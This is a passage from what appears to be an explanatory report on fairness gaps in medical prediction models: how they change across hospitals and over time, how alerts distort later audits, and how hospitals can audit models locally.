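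One reason may be that a model can achieve equal error rates by recognizing each patient's group. Suppose a network finds 85% of ill patients in group A and 75% in group B. During debiasing, it learns to recognize B's patients from the image and flag them more readily, which raises B's rate to 85%. At a hospital with a different scanner, it recognizes only half of B's patients, so B's rate falls to 80% and a 5-point gap opens. A network that found the disease equally well in both groups without recognizing either group would not have this weakness.

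Luck is another possible reason, because the smallest of many measured gaps is usually smaller than the true gap. The amount of group information in a network's features may be more stable. Yang and colleagues did not distinguish between these explanations.

The statistical evidence for the rule is also weaker than the published p-value of below 10⁻⁹³ implies. The researchers seem to have obtained that value by comparing 1,000 resampled averages for each rule, so they could have made it smaller by resampling more often. The 42 combinations, 16 of which come from Stanford, also share trained models and many patients. The result is a reasonable guide to which rule works better on average across these collections, but it doesn't establish how the chosen model will perform at any one hospital.

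### Doubts about hiding the group

Theory gives reasons to be wary of taking this rule to its limit. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, distinguish two goals that developers often confuse. Suppose Z is a model's internal summary of a patient, A the group and Y the label. Marginal invariance requires Z to have the same distribution in every group. Class-conditional invariance requires this only among people with the same label:

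Marginal: P(Z | A = a) = P(Z)

Class-conditional: P(Z | Y = y, A = a) = P(Z | Y = y)

Under marginal invariance, a model that sees only Z and uses a single threshold must flag the same share of each group. That is demographic parity, which an accurate model cannot satisfy when the illness is more common in one group. If e_A and e_B are the shares of each group that the model classifies wrongly, and π_A and π_B are the prevalences, then

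e_A + e_B ≥ |π_A − π_B|

With prevalences of 30% and 10%, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points, and all of that error may fall on one group. Class-conditional invariance leads to equalized odds instead, but it can hide real differences in severity. If ill patients in B are usually sicker than those in A, the model must represent a severe case in B the same way as a milder case in A.

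Parikh and colleagues tested both goals with a method that removes group information more completely than most other methods do. The table gives their results on two census datasets, Adult (predicting income) and Dutch (predicting occupation), and on a dataset about crime in US communities.

| Dataset | Information removed | AUC | Demographic parity gap (points) | Equalized odds gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
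| Adult | None | 0.89 | 40 | 28 |
| Adult | All group information | 0.79 | 4 | 40 |
| Adult | Group information within each label | 0.86 | 17 | 8 |
| Dutch | None | 0.90 | 30 | 5 |
| Dutch | All group information | 0.71 | 1 | 31 |
| Dutch | Group information within each label | 0.89 | 27 | 3 |
| Communities and Crime | None | 0.85 | 43 | 20 |
| Communities and Crime | All group information | 0.67 | 5 | 28 |
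| Communities and Crime | Group information within each label | 0.85 | 40 | 28 |

Removing all group information nearly eliminated the demographic parity gap, but it increased the equalized odds gap every time and sharply reduced accuracy. Removing group information within each label worked much better on the two census datasets but increased the equalized odds gap on the crime data.

If only prevalence differs at a new hospital, class-conditional invariance still holds there, but marginal invariance generally does not. Surprisingly, DANN had the smallest average gap on outside data in Yang's study, even though it aims at marginal invariance and a related method, CDANN, aims at class-conditional invariance.

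Parikh and colleagues offer a possible explanation for earlier successes of this sort. They found that most well-known methods fail to remove group information completely, and they suggest that partial removal acts as regularization, which keeps a network from relying on fragile patterns. If so, discouraging a network from encoding the group could help, but the benefit could disappear if all group information were removed. The two studies would then be compatible, since the models that Yang and colleagues ranked all retained some group information.

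Neither the earlier theorem on fair representations nor the new study shows whether a model that is fair at one hospital will be fair at another. The theorem applies to training and test data with the same distribution, and the study trained and tested each model on data from a single source.

*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, November 2026) supports partial removal. Askari and Golnari erased the information about age, sex and race that a linear classifier could read from the features of large pretrained image models, then trained new diagnostic models on what was left. This reduced the age gaps in underdiagnosis. Because they changed the features directly, their result is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation across models. But the erasure removes only what a linear classifier can use. They also tested it within one collection of X-rays, so it is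 not a replication of Yang's finding about other hospitals. They fitted the erasure on all patients, including the test patients, and present it as an analytical tool rather than a method for clinics.

If several models have similar accuracy and similarly small fairness gaps at the hospital where they were developed, a developer can therefore sensibly choose the one that encodes the least information about group membership. This can be the wrong aim when group membership is medically relevant, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge with the example of sex and breast cancer.

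### Testing which shift occurred

Choosing a better remedy requires knowing what changed between the hospitals. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) developed tests to identify these changes in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*. They begin with a diagram of which variables influence which. In dermatology, for example, age and sex influence which skin condition a patient has, and all three influence the photograph. They then test whether each variable differs between sites after accounting for the variables that influence it.

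Suppose a skin condition affects 2% of people under 60 and 10% of older people at both hospitals. If 20% of patients are over 60 at the first hospital and 40% at the second, overall prevalence is 3.6% at the first and 5.2% at the second. The difference comes entirely from age. To test whether age and sex explain a difference like this, Schrouff and colleagues train a model to predict the hospital from a patient's age and sex, then use its predictions to weight the patients so that both hospitals have the same mix of ages and sexes. If prevalence still differs, the hospital itself has a direct effect on the label. Images have too many pixels to compare one by one, so for these they compare the outputs of a trained diagnostic model.

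On dermatology data, the procedure raised a false alarm in about 5% of comparisons between random halves of the same dataset, as intended. When some younger patients with one condition were removed, it correctly identified the altered variables. However, the tests need enough patients from both sites, and a non-significant result does not show that nothing changed.

Schrouff and colleagues applied the tests to a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. They trained it on 12,024 cases from 17 sites in two US states and counted a case as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three predictions. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on 1,924 held-out US cases and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

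The tests detected changes in every part of the data. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 instead of 40. After weighting for age and sex, three of the 27 diagnostic categories still differed significantly in frequency. The images also differed for patients with the same age, sex and condition. For example, women over 65 with a common kind of benign growth had a median of three photographs per case in the US and five in Colombia. Schrouff and colleagues call this kind of shift compound because it affects several variables at once.

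Their other application used data from several intensive-care units at one Boston hospital. They trained a model to predict which patients would stay longer than three days, using 80% of the 17,641 patients from the medical, surgical and trauma units. They then tested it on a held-out 10% of those patients and on 10,442 patients from the two cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both settings, but the pattern across age groups changed. Patients aged 45 to 64 had some of the worse predictions in the general units and some of the better ones in the cardiac units, which a simple comparison of gap sizes would miss. The gap between men and women rose from 1 point in the general units to 2.7 in the cardiac units.

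The researchers then debiased the model by adjusting its predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups. For patients from the general units, this reduced the equalized odds gap nearly to zero and the accuracy gap from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, the same adjustment increased the equalized odds gap from 5 points to 16 and the accuracy gap to 11.4.

The adjustment failed because it corrected the errors the model made in the general units. Shifting a model's predictions in favor of people aged 45 to 64 helps in a unit where the model underserves them, but it worsens the imbalance in a unit where the model already favors them. The tests showed that the cardiac patients differed in age, sex, other illnesses and treatments. The underlying cause was probably the reason for admission, which was not among the model's inputs.

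Schrouff and colleagues explain that debiasing a model at one hospital guarantees fairness at another only in special cases, mainly when demographic mix is the sole difference between them. One alternative is to restrict the model to features whose relationships stay the same at both hospitals. In the intensive-care example, no features met the conditions, so the model would have had nothing to base its predictions on. Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting some data early from the places where a model may be used, so that developers can test for shifts before choosing a remedy.

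### A bound on the new gap

Without labeled data from the new hospital, an auditor can still limit how much the gap could grow, provided there is a limit on how different the patients are. Let P be the distribution of inputs, such as X-rays, among group A's ill patients at home, and Q the distribution among A's ill patients at the new hospital. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set S of inputs:

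d_A = max over S of |P(S) − Q(S)|

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. When patients fall into a few types, it is half the sum of the absolute differences in the proportion of each type. Suppose that at the home hospital 50% of A's ill patients have mild disease, 30% moderate and 20% severe, and that at the new hospital the figures are 53%, 29% and 18%. If the patients differ in no other way, the distance is (0.03 + 0.01 + 0.02)/2, or 0.03.

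A finished model with a fixed threshold flags a fixed set of inputs, F. Its true positive rate for group A is P(F) at home and Q(F) at the new hospital. Since F is one of the sets over which the maximum is taken, the rate cannot change by more than the distance:

|TPR_A(new) − TPR_A(home)| = |Q(F) − P(F)| ≤ d_A

The same reasoning applies to group B, even if it has its own threshold. In the worst case, one group's rate rises by the full distance while the other's falls by it, so

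|gap at the new hospital| ≤ |gap at home| + d_A + d_B

If the gap is 1 point at the original hospital and the distances are 0.03 and 0.05, the gap at the new hospital could be as large as 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 points. An auditor who tolerates at most 5 points could not certify this model, even though the hospitals are quite similar.

The home gap is an estimate, so a certificate must use its upper confidence limit. In the earlier audit, with 1,000 ill patients per group and measured rates of 85% and 84%, that limit was 3.7 points, which makes the bound 11.7 points. Including more patients from the home hospital would bring the bound closer to 9 points, but no lower.

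Finding the distances is harder. If a classifier can tell which of two hospitals an ill patient's X-ray came from 90% of the time, with equal numbers from each, the distance is at least 0.8, because the best possible accuracy at distance d is (1 + d)/2. The bound would then permit almost any gap. This is realistic, since Yang and colleagues cite chest X-ray models that used the hospital as a shortcut. The distance includes every difference between the two scanners' images, though most of these differences may not affect the diagnosis.

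An auditor can avoid this by comparing the distributions of the model's scores instead of its inputs, because the decision depends only on the score. The distance between the score distributions is never larger than the distance between the input distributions, and is often much smaller. But to calculate it for ill patients, someone has to know who is ill at the new hospital.

### What published guarantees require

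An auditor who makes stronger assumptions can use less information. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) derives limits for two cases in which only part of the data changes.

The first is covariate shift, where the mix of patients differs but people with the same characteristics carry the same risk. Let β be the share of a group that the model flags at home. Let ω be a weight for each kind of patient, equal to how common that kind is at the new hospital divided by how common it is at home. The new flagging rate is the average of ω over the flagged patients, counting everyone else as zero, so the change in the rate is the covariance between ω and the decision to flag. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which gives

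demographic parity gap (new) ≤ demographic parity gap (home) + √[β_A(1 − β_A)Var(ω_A)] + √[β_B(1 − β_B)Var(ω_B)]

Suppose half of each group is over 60 at the original hospital, and the share at the new hospital differs by 5 points. The weights are then 1.1 and 0.9, with a variance of 0.01. If the model flags 20% of each group, each square root is 0.04, so the gap could grow by up to 8 points. This limit is conservative. Even if every flagged patient were over 60, a 5-point increase in the share of patients over 60 would raise a group's flagging rate only from 20% to 22%.

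This formula covers demographic parity but not missed illness. To bound the equal opportunity gap under covariate shift, Chen and colleagues need limits on each group's true positive rate at the new hospital. If group A's rate must lie between 80% and 86% and group B's between 78% and 85%, the gap cannot exceed 8 percentage points, but the auditor still has to justify those ranges.

Chen and colleagues also consider label shift, where only the prevalence in each group changes. Like Asiaee and Aryan, they find that gaps in error rates then stay the same. The demographic parity gap can still grow, because each group's flagging rate shifts by the change in its prevalence multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. If those rates are 85% and 10% and each group's prevalence may change by 10 points, each group could add 7.5 points to the gap, for a total of 15. The gap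 can grow more for a more accurate model, because its flagging rate follows the prevalence more closely.

Under the same assumption, an auditor can estimate the new prevalence without any diagnoses. The share of a group that the model flags is

flagged = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Suppose the model flagged 85% of ill people and 10% of healthy people in group B at its original hospital, and flags 25% of the group at the new one. The estimated share of the group who are ill is then π = (0.25 − 0.10)/(0.85 − 0.10), or 20%. Asiaee and Aryan use such estimates to correct the model's scores and reset its thresholds for demographic parity. If the model flags more people because of a new scanner, the calculation will overestimate how many are ill.

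Giguere and colleagues (2022) address demographic shift, in which the proportions of the groups change but the mix of patients within each group stays the same. In their method, which *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) explains, the developer trains a model on one part of the data and uses the rest to calculate a high-confidence upper limit on its unfairness in the new population. The developer needs to know the new proportions, or at least a range for each. If the limit is too high, the method returns no model, which is a useful safeguard for a hospital that would otherwise install the best of several bad models.

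Changing the ratio of women to men does not alter either sex's true positive rate under this assumption. But a change in the mix of patients within a group the auditor compares can alter that group's rate. Suppose a model finds 90% of ill patients over 60 and 70% of younger ones, regardless of sex, and half of the ill patients of each sex at the home hospital are over 60. If that share is between 30% and 60% among women at the new hospital and stays at 50% among men, the women's rate will be between 76% and 82%. The men's rate will be 80%, so the gap can't exceed 4 percentage points.

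| Guarantee | What may change | What the auditor must know or assume | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation bound | Anything about the ill patients | The distance between each group's ill patients at the two hospitals | The gap in true positive rates grows by at most the sum of the distances |
| Chen and colleagues, covariate shift | The mix of characteristics in each group | The variance of the weights, and that risk stays the same for the same characteristics | A limit on the demographic parity gap |
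| Chen and colleagues and Asiaee and Aryan, prevalence shift | Prevalence in each group | That ill patients look the same at both hospitals, and so do well patients | Error-rate gaps stay the same, and the demographic parity gap has a limit |
| Giguere and colleagues, demographic shift | The proportions of the groups | The new proportions or a range for each, and that nothing changes within groups | A high-confidence limit on unfairness, or no model |

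Chen and colleagues checked their limits against about 1.6 million US census records, not medical data, using models that predict whether a person earns over $50,000. Moving a model from one state to another roughly resembled covariate shift, and the limit on the demographic parity gap was useful only for some thresholds. Changes over time within a state looked more like label shift, and there the limit was too high but of the right order of magnitude.

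Hospitals pose a harder problem. Chen and colleagues warn that combining their limits for covariate and label shift requires extra information about how the data changed, yet both medical shifts that Schrouff and colleagues examined were compound. For the Colombian dermatology patients, none of the assumptions in the last three rows of the table would have held.

Only the total variation bound would still apply at another hospital, and it requires information about patients there with confirmed diagnoses. A hospital with enough confirmed cases in each group to estimate the distances can calculate the true positive rates directly.

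## How fairness changes after deployment

When a hospital measures a model's error rates on its own patients, the results describe only the period when the hospital collected the data. The gap between groups can change later even if nobody changes the model. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* calls this fairness drift, where performance changes by different amounts in different groups.

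### How a gap opens at one hospital

A single hospital can change over time in many of the ways that hospitals differ from one another. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, lists new treatment guidelines, new laboratory hardware and changes in disease prevalence as reasons predictions fail. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto uses CHARTwatch, a model that predicts which patients on its wards will die or need intensive care. Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues (2022) report in *From compute to care* that its introduction coincided with the pandemic and with a change in how the hospital measured a critical laboratory test.

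New equipment can reduce a model's accuracy more for one group than for another. Suppose a model flags patients whose level of a blood marker is above 50, and finds 85 of 100 ill patients in group A and 84 of 100 in group B. The laboratory then buys an analyzer whose readings are 10% lower, so the model flags only patients who would have measured above about 56 on the old one. If 3 of the ill patients in A and 12 of those in B had levels between 50 and 56 on the old analyzer, the true positive rates fall to 82% and 72%, and the gap between the groups grows from 1 percentage point to 10.

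A new treatment can make a model miscalibrated for one group. If a drug halves the risk of a complication but doctors prescribe it mainly to group A, a score of 20% may still be correct for group B but twice the real risk in group A. New coding rules can also raise scores by increasing the number of diagnoses recorded for a patient, even if the patient is no sicker. If many new patients arrive who are harder to diagnose and mostly belong to one group, the model can become less accurate for that group.

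Some changes last only a few days. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that predicts missed appointments in a New York health system. The model's AUC was 0.646 on ordinary days but fell by as much as 0.084 during severe weather.

### Ten years of surgical predictions

The most detailed evidence on fairness drift comes from US veterans' hospitals. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) collected records of 1,739,666 surgical cases from 2013 to 2023. They trained three models to predict whether a patient would die, have an unplanned readmission or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The models used the same kinds of information as a well-known surgical risk calculator and did not use race as an input.

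Davis and colleagues trained each model on 70% of the 2013 cases, tuned it on 10% and tested it on the other 20%. They then checked its performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing women with men and Black patients with White patients. They gave each model one threshold for all patients, choosing the one that maximized the average of the true positive rate and the specificity (the share of well patients the model does not flag).

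The table shows the gaps between women and men. A positive number means that the measure was higher for women.

| Model | Accuracy gap in 2013 (points) | True positive rate gap in 2013 (points, 95% interval) | Accuracy gap after 2013, original model | Effect of updating on the accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 12.5 | 8.6 (−22.5 to 21.5) | Grew | Slowed its growth |
| Readmission | 9.6 | −13.8 (−22.2 to −7.3) | Grew | Returned it to near its initial size |
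| Pneumonia | 9.0 | −17.9 (−34.4 to −1.4) | Grew | No significant effect |

Accuracy was higher for women, but the models for readmission and pneumonia also missed more of women's complications. Women had fewer complications than men, so a shared threshold probably caused both results, as in the chest X-ray models. Accuracy here mainly reflects false alarms because most patients have no complication.

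For deaths, the initial audit could not show which sex the model served better. The interval for the gap in true positive rates ran from −0.225 to 0.215, which allows for either a large disadvantage or a large advantage for women. The 2013 test set had about 34,500 cases, but only about 2,600 involved women, and fewer than 30 of those women died.

Over the next decade, the accuracy and specificity gaps between women and men grew in all three original models. In the pneumonia model, accuracy fell for both Black and White patients but further for Black patients, so a race gap opened. In the readmission model, overall performance declined while the race gaps remained stable. A hospital that monitored only overall performance could not have detected this difference between the two models.

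### Why one gap shrank while another grew

In the original pneumonia model, the calibration gap between women and men narrowed while the accuracy gap widened. Davis and colleagues measured calibration by the average distance between predicted and observed risk. In 2013 this error was about 0.4 points larger for women, although the interval for the difference extended to zero. The error then stayed about the same for women and increased for men, narrowing the gap. Men's accuracy was already lower and declined further, which widened the accuracy gap.

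The model might initially overestimate women's risk of pneumonia by 0.6 points and men's by 0.2, and wrongly flag 10% of well women and 20% of well men. If a change in coding then adds 0.4 points to men's average score without changing their real risk, the calibration gap disappears, because the model now overestimates both groups' risk by 0.6 points. But if the higher scores push another 5% of well men over the threshold, the specificity gap grows from 10 points to 15. An auditor who checked only calibration would conclude that the model had become fairer, although it had not improved for either group.

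Davis and colleagues did not identify what caused the drift, but their data are consistent with scores rising faster than risk. The share of patients with a record of complicated hypertension rose from 5.9% in 2013 to 10.5% in later years, and the shares with heart failure and renal failure also rose, while the rates of death and pneumonia changed little. In the readmission model, the true positive rate rose as accuracy fell, as happens when a model flags more people.

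### What updating the models did

Davis and colleagues also ran a second version of each model, which software updated whenever overall calibration worsened. The software could leave the model unchanged or adjust its scores in one of three ways, using combined data from recent patients in all groups. It recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

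As the table shows, these updates brought the sex gap in accuracy close to its initial size only for readmission. For pneumonia, the updates had no statistically significant effect on the gap, although the paper's discussion describes some improvement. They also improved calibration more for men than for women, leaving a larger calibration gap than in the original model. They raised accuracy for both Black and White patients but did not close the gap that had opened between the two groups.

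Updating succeeded for readmission, but it also lowered the model's overall true positive rate below its 2013 level, so the model missed a larger share of readmissions. Whether the hospitals would have been better off depends on how they weigh false alarms against missed readmissions.

Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory, and they did not correct for the number of comparisons, though they used a stricter significance threshold of 0.01. The patients were 91% male, and the other racial groups were too small to analyze. Each quarter had on average about 3,700 cases involving women, with fewer than 40 deaths among them, so quarterly estimates of missed deaths among women are very imprecise. The clearest trends concern false alarms and don't establish that the models came to miss more illness in one group. The researchers did not debias the models, so the study does not test whether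 a gap closed by debiasing stays closed.

In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) compared ways of retraining a model with new data. Their model predicts the weeks in which a young person with type 1 diabetes will have more than three long episodes of very high blood sugar. They divided each of four datasets, with 496 participants in all, into six batches by date. The table shows the average gap in true positive rates, in percentage points, under each strategy.

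| Data used for each update | Sex | Age | Caregiver's education | Family income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model kept) | 21 | 16 | 25 | 19 |
| Latest batch only | 13 | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Random sample of all past data | 17 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| All past data | 16 | 12 | 17 | 17 |

On average, retraining on only the latest batch produced larger gaps than the other two retraining strategies on three of the four attributes, but the smallest gap by sex. These results only partly support Bilionis and colleagues' conclusion that this strategy consistently widens disparities. Each batch had roughly 17 to 30 patients, so chance could explain many of the differences. Retraining on more of the past data also gave a higher AUC, about 0.65 compared with 0.61, so it is the safer choice here for both fairness and performance.

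Updating a model for everyone can also harm people it was working for. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tested this on models moved to a different state or hospital. In a task predicting health insurance, general updates reduced performance in some subgroups, and an update aimed at the subgroups that had lost accuracy did better than the general updates.

### Gaps in models that hospitals are using

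The surgical and diabetes models made predictions from past records. Noori and colleagues instead followed a live system, BEACON, which warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in an intensive-care unit in Bern, Switzerland. Over 114 days and 212 patients, its AUC for circulatory failure was 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men. For respiratory failure, it was 0.97 for patients under 50 and 0.82 for those 65 and over.

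When Noori and colleagues split the pilot into 18-day periods, the sex gap in AUC for circulatory failure reached 0.311 in early February 2026, enough to trigger a statistical warning, but soon shrank. They think the spike probably reflected small groups, which is plausible because the whole pilot included only 64 women. The spike is therefore weak evidence of drift, though the lower overall AUC for women deserves a larger study.

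Other systems show smaller differences by sex. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* studied a model that predicts deaths among 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in the Toronto area, and found that performance varied by age but not by sex. *Equity signals from a deployed early warning model* found that CHARTwatch had similar true positive rates across the groups compared, but more false alarms among the oldest patients. That audit used data from before deployment, when clinicians could not yet respond to the alerts.

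### When an alert prevents the event it predicted

After deployment, the model affects the data that auditors use to judge it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If a doctor responds to an alert with fluids and hydrocortisone and prevents the drop in blood pressure, the correct alert is recorded as a false alarm.

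This can create an apparent gap if clinicians respond more often for one group. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, of whom 100 will have a dangerous drop in blood pressure unless treated. In each group, the model flags 80 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900. Clinicians act on 75% of alerts in A and 25% in B, and treatment prevents 80% of the drops that would otherwise occur.

| | Group A | Group B |
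|---|---|---|
| Events expected without the alerts | 100 | 100 |
| Events the model predicted | 80 | 80 |
| Events prevented | 48 | 16 |
| Events recorded | 52 | 84 |
| Recorded true positive rate | 32/52 = 62% | 64/84 = 76% |
| Recorded false positive rate | 138/948 = 15% | 106/916 = 12% |

The model predicts equally well for both groups, but by both measures it now looks worse for A, the group that benefits more from it. A developer might respond by raising B's threshold until the recorded true positive rates match. That would lower the real detection rate from 80% to about 67% for B, whose alerts clinicians already neglect.

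The same process can hide a real gap. If the model predicted 90 of the 100 events in A and still 80 in B, clinicians would prevent 54 of the predicted events in A. That would leave 36 predicted events and 10 missed ones. The recorded rates would be 78% in A and 76% in B, so a 10-point gap would appear as 2 points.

Two deployed systems suggest that such differences between groups are realistic. *Evaluating Equity in Usage and Effectiveness of the CONCERN Early Warning System* analyzed a four-hospital randomized trial of a model that predicts deterioration from nurses' documentation. Clinicians opened the model's detailed predictions at similar rates for all demographic groups. The system was associated with a 36% lower risk of in-hospital death overall, but a 58% lower risk among patients whose primary language was not English. If the alerts prevented more deaths in that group, an audit based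 on later deaths would count more of the group's correct alerts as false.

The other example is CHARTwatch, an early warning model. After its introduction, the share of homeless patients with new code status orders, which record a patient's wishes about resuscitation, rose from 2.7% to 27.5%. *Equity signals from a deployed early warning model* reports no significant change among other patients. The evaluation compared two periods without randomization and had no data on how clinicians used the alerts, so the model may not have caused the increase. Neither evaluation measured how responding differently to different groups would distort a later fairness audit.

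### Why leaving out treated patients does not help

An auditor might try to avoid the problem by excluding patients whom clinicians treated after an alert. In the example, that leaves 20 predicted and 20 missed events in A, and 60 predicted and 20 missed events in B. The true positive rates then appear to be 50% and 75%, so the false gap grows from about 15 points to 25. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) explains that untreated patients disproportionately have low predicted risk. It also uses simulations to examine how excessive trust in a model can delay the discovery that its performance has declined.

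A better correction estimates what would have happened without the alerts. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, assume that a model affects treatment only through its alerts. Events among unflagged patients are then unaffected, and

true positive rate without the alerts' effect = 1 − (events among unflagged patients / events expected without the alerts)

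In both groups in the example, the corrected rate is 1 − 20/100, or 80%, which is correct. The auditor observes the 20 missed events but has to estimate the total of 100, usually by adding the number of events that treatment prevented to the number recorded. If the estimate of prevented events were a quarter too low in both groups, the corrected rates would be 77% and 79%, and the false gap would shrink to 2 points.

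In simulations by Ansari and colleagues, raising the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points made the recorded true positive rate about 40% too low in relative terms. Their correction closely recovered the true values. It requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works and, like the reweighting of tested patients, can give wrong results if doctors act on information missing from the records. A fairness audit needs this estimate for each group, since an error in only one group would create a false gap between groups. The method covers models that make a single prediction per patient, so it does not fit a system like BEACON, which updates its predictions continually.

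BEACON's alerts may also affect the measurements that the model uses. In the four hours after an alarm for circulatory failure, 74% of patients had a test for lactate, a sign of poor circulation, compared with 60% at other times. Noori and colleagues note that clinicians may have been reacting to the patient's condition rather than to the alarm. They also found that the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 when the last lactate test was under 2 hours old to 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old, even in patients who were about to deteriorate. If staff tested one group less often, the model could give that group lower risk scores, raise fewer alarms and so prompt fewer tests. Noori and colleagues did not check whether this happened.

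### Predictions that make themselves true

Feedback can also make a harmful model look accurate. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant. The patient does not get ECMO and dies, so the prediction appears correct. After enough such cases, a retrained model predicts 0% survival for these patients, even if better ECMO technology could now save some of them.

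An audit would find few errors in this group because the hospital acted on the predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) warns against treating a high AUC after deployment as proof of benefit, or a lower one as proof of harm. The paper also shows that a model well calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions. If doctors used the scores to choose better treatments, patients with a given score would have different outcomes than before, and the scores would no longer match those outcomes.

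### Retraining on altered outcomes

Retraining a model on these records can turn an apparent gap into a real one. In the blood pressure example, both groups originally had a 10% risk, but the records now show 5.2% in A and 8.4% in B. A new model that can infer a patient's group will assign lower risk to A's patients and flag fewer of them. The hospital would then lose some of the alerts that were preventing the most events.

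*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) notes that actions taken in response to a model can undermine the fairness measures used to design it. The size of the effect depends on how often alerts change care. Vaid and colleagues simulated the process with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) reports that a model for predicting deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after retraining.

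The effect was much smaller for CHARTwatch. For *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts, then used the results to simulate retraining. In the simulation closest to actual use, about one alert in ten led to an effective intervention. Each retraining changed AUC by less than 2%, but the changes added up. Colacci and colleagues measured overall performance, so their result does not rule out a larger effect in a group whose alerts clinicians act on more often.

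Researchers found that removing flagged patients who had no event from the data before retraining may help, since treatment may have prevented the event. In the blood pressure example, this would remove the 48 misleading records in group A and the 16 in group B. It would also remove the 90 genuine false alarms in each group, so the retrained model could not learn from those mistakes.

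## How audits are repeated where the model is used

A hospital can avoid some of the problems with outside test data by auditing the model on its own patients, then repeating the audit for as long as it uses the model. According to the FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), manufacturers and others mostly evaluate AI devices with retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments".

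### Setting the terms in advance

Before looking at any results, the hospital writes down which groups it will compare, on which measures, how large a gap it will tolerate and how often it will check. It should also set a minimum detection rate for every group, to guard against leveling down.

The FDA draft guidance lists subgroups for manufacturers. Besides sex, age, race and ethnicity, it includes the clinical site, the equipment (such as the brand of camera) and, where relevant, the skill of the user. A hospital with two kinds of scanner can therefore compare patients scanned on one with patients scanned on the other.

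Under the same draft, manufacturers are expected to include enough patients for a statistically firm result in a subgroup only if they make a specific claim about that subgroup. Otherwise, "reasonable numbers" of patients are enough. A hospital that receives a manufacturer's table showing similar results across subgroups still has to check whether the confidence intervals fall within its own tolerance.

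### Running the model silently

In a silent run, the software makes predictions for current patients but shows them to nobody, so clinicians' responses to alerts cannot distort the recorded outcomes. The run also uses the hospital's own scanners, coding habits and data feeds. The software should record which version of the model made each prediction, as the FDA draft recommends for clinical studies.

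The number of ill patients determines how long the run must last. Suppose a hospital sees 25 ill patients from group B each month, and at least as many from group A. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, an equivalence test needs about 220 ill patients per group to have a good chance of passing a fair model, which would take about nine months. With a tolerance of 5 points, it needs about 870 per group, which would take almost three years.

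If the model is good, patients go without its benefits during a silent run. A hospital might reasonably start using the model after it passes at 10 points and keep collecting data toward the stricter test, but from then on the audit has to account for the effects of treatment. A silent run also doesn't test whether clinicians will act on alerts equally often for each group.

### Finding the patients the model missed

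If the hospital investigates only flagged patients, it will never discover the illnesses the model missed. It therefore needs to examine a random sample of unflagged patients too.

Suppose the model flags 300 of 2,000 patients in group B, and doctors confirm that 168 of them are ill. The hospital then examines a random quarter of the 1,700 unflagged patients, or 425 people, and finds 8 who are ill. Each of them represents four unflagged patients, so the model missed an estimated 32, and

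true positive rate = 168 / (168 + 8 × 4) = 84%

The estimate depends heavily on those 8 people. The 95% margin of error on the number of missed patients is about 19 either way, so the true positive rate could be between about 77% and 93%.

The hospital can reduce the margin by choosing more patients whose scores were just below the threshold. Examining half of the 300 patients with the highest scores among those not flagged, and a fifth of the rest, requires about the same number of examinations. It reduces the margin from 19 to about 14 if 24 of the 32 missed patients are among those 300. The hospital must still choose patients at random within each band and weight the results by 2 in the upper band and 5 in the lower one.

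### Acting on the result

The hospital compares the groups and applies the limits it set at the start. The table shows one way to do this, with a tolerance of 5 points and a 90% confidence interval for the gap.

| Interval for the gap (points) | During the silent run | Once the model is in use |
|---|---|---|
| −1.7 to 3.7 | Start using the model | Continue |
| −3.2 to 5.2 | Collect more data | Continue if the last audit passed, and collect more data |
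| 6 to 14 | Adjust the model and audit it on new patients | Adjust or suspend it |

Withdrawing a model can harm the group it serves badly. If the model misses 25% of ill patients in group B but doctors working without it miss 40%, removing it would leave more of B's patients undiagnosed. The hospital could instead keep the model and have a second doctor review group B's unflagged patients until a better version is available.

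In a November talk, Marcus Schabacker, who heads the health care safety nonprofit ECRI, argued that health systems should settle who has authority over a tool before introducing it. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), which describes the talk, distinguishes three powers: overriding one result, suspending the tool across a unit, and deciding that it is safe to use again. It adds that drills can test whether the plan works.

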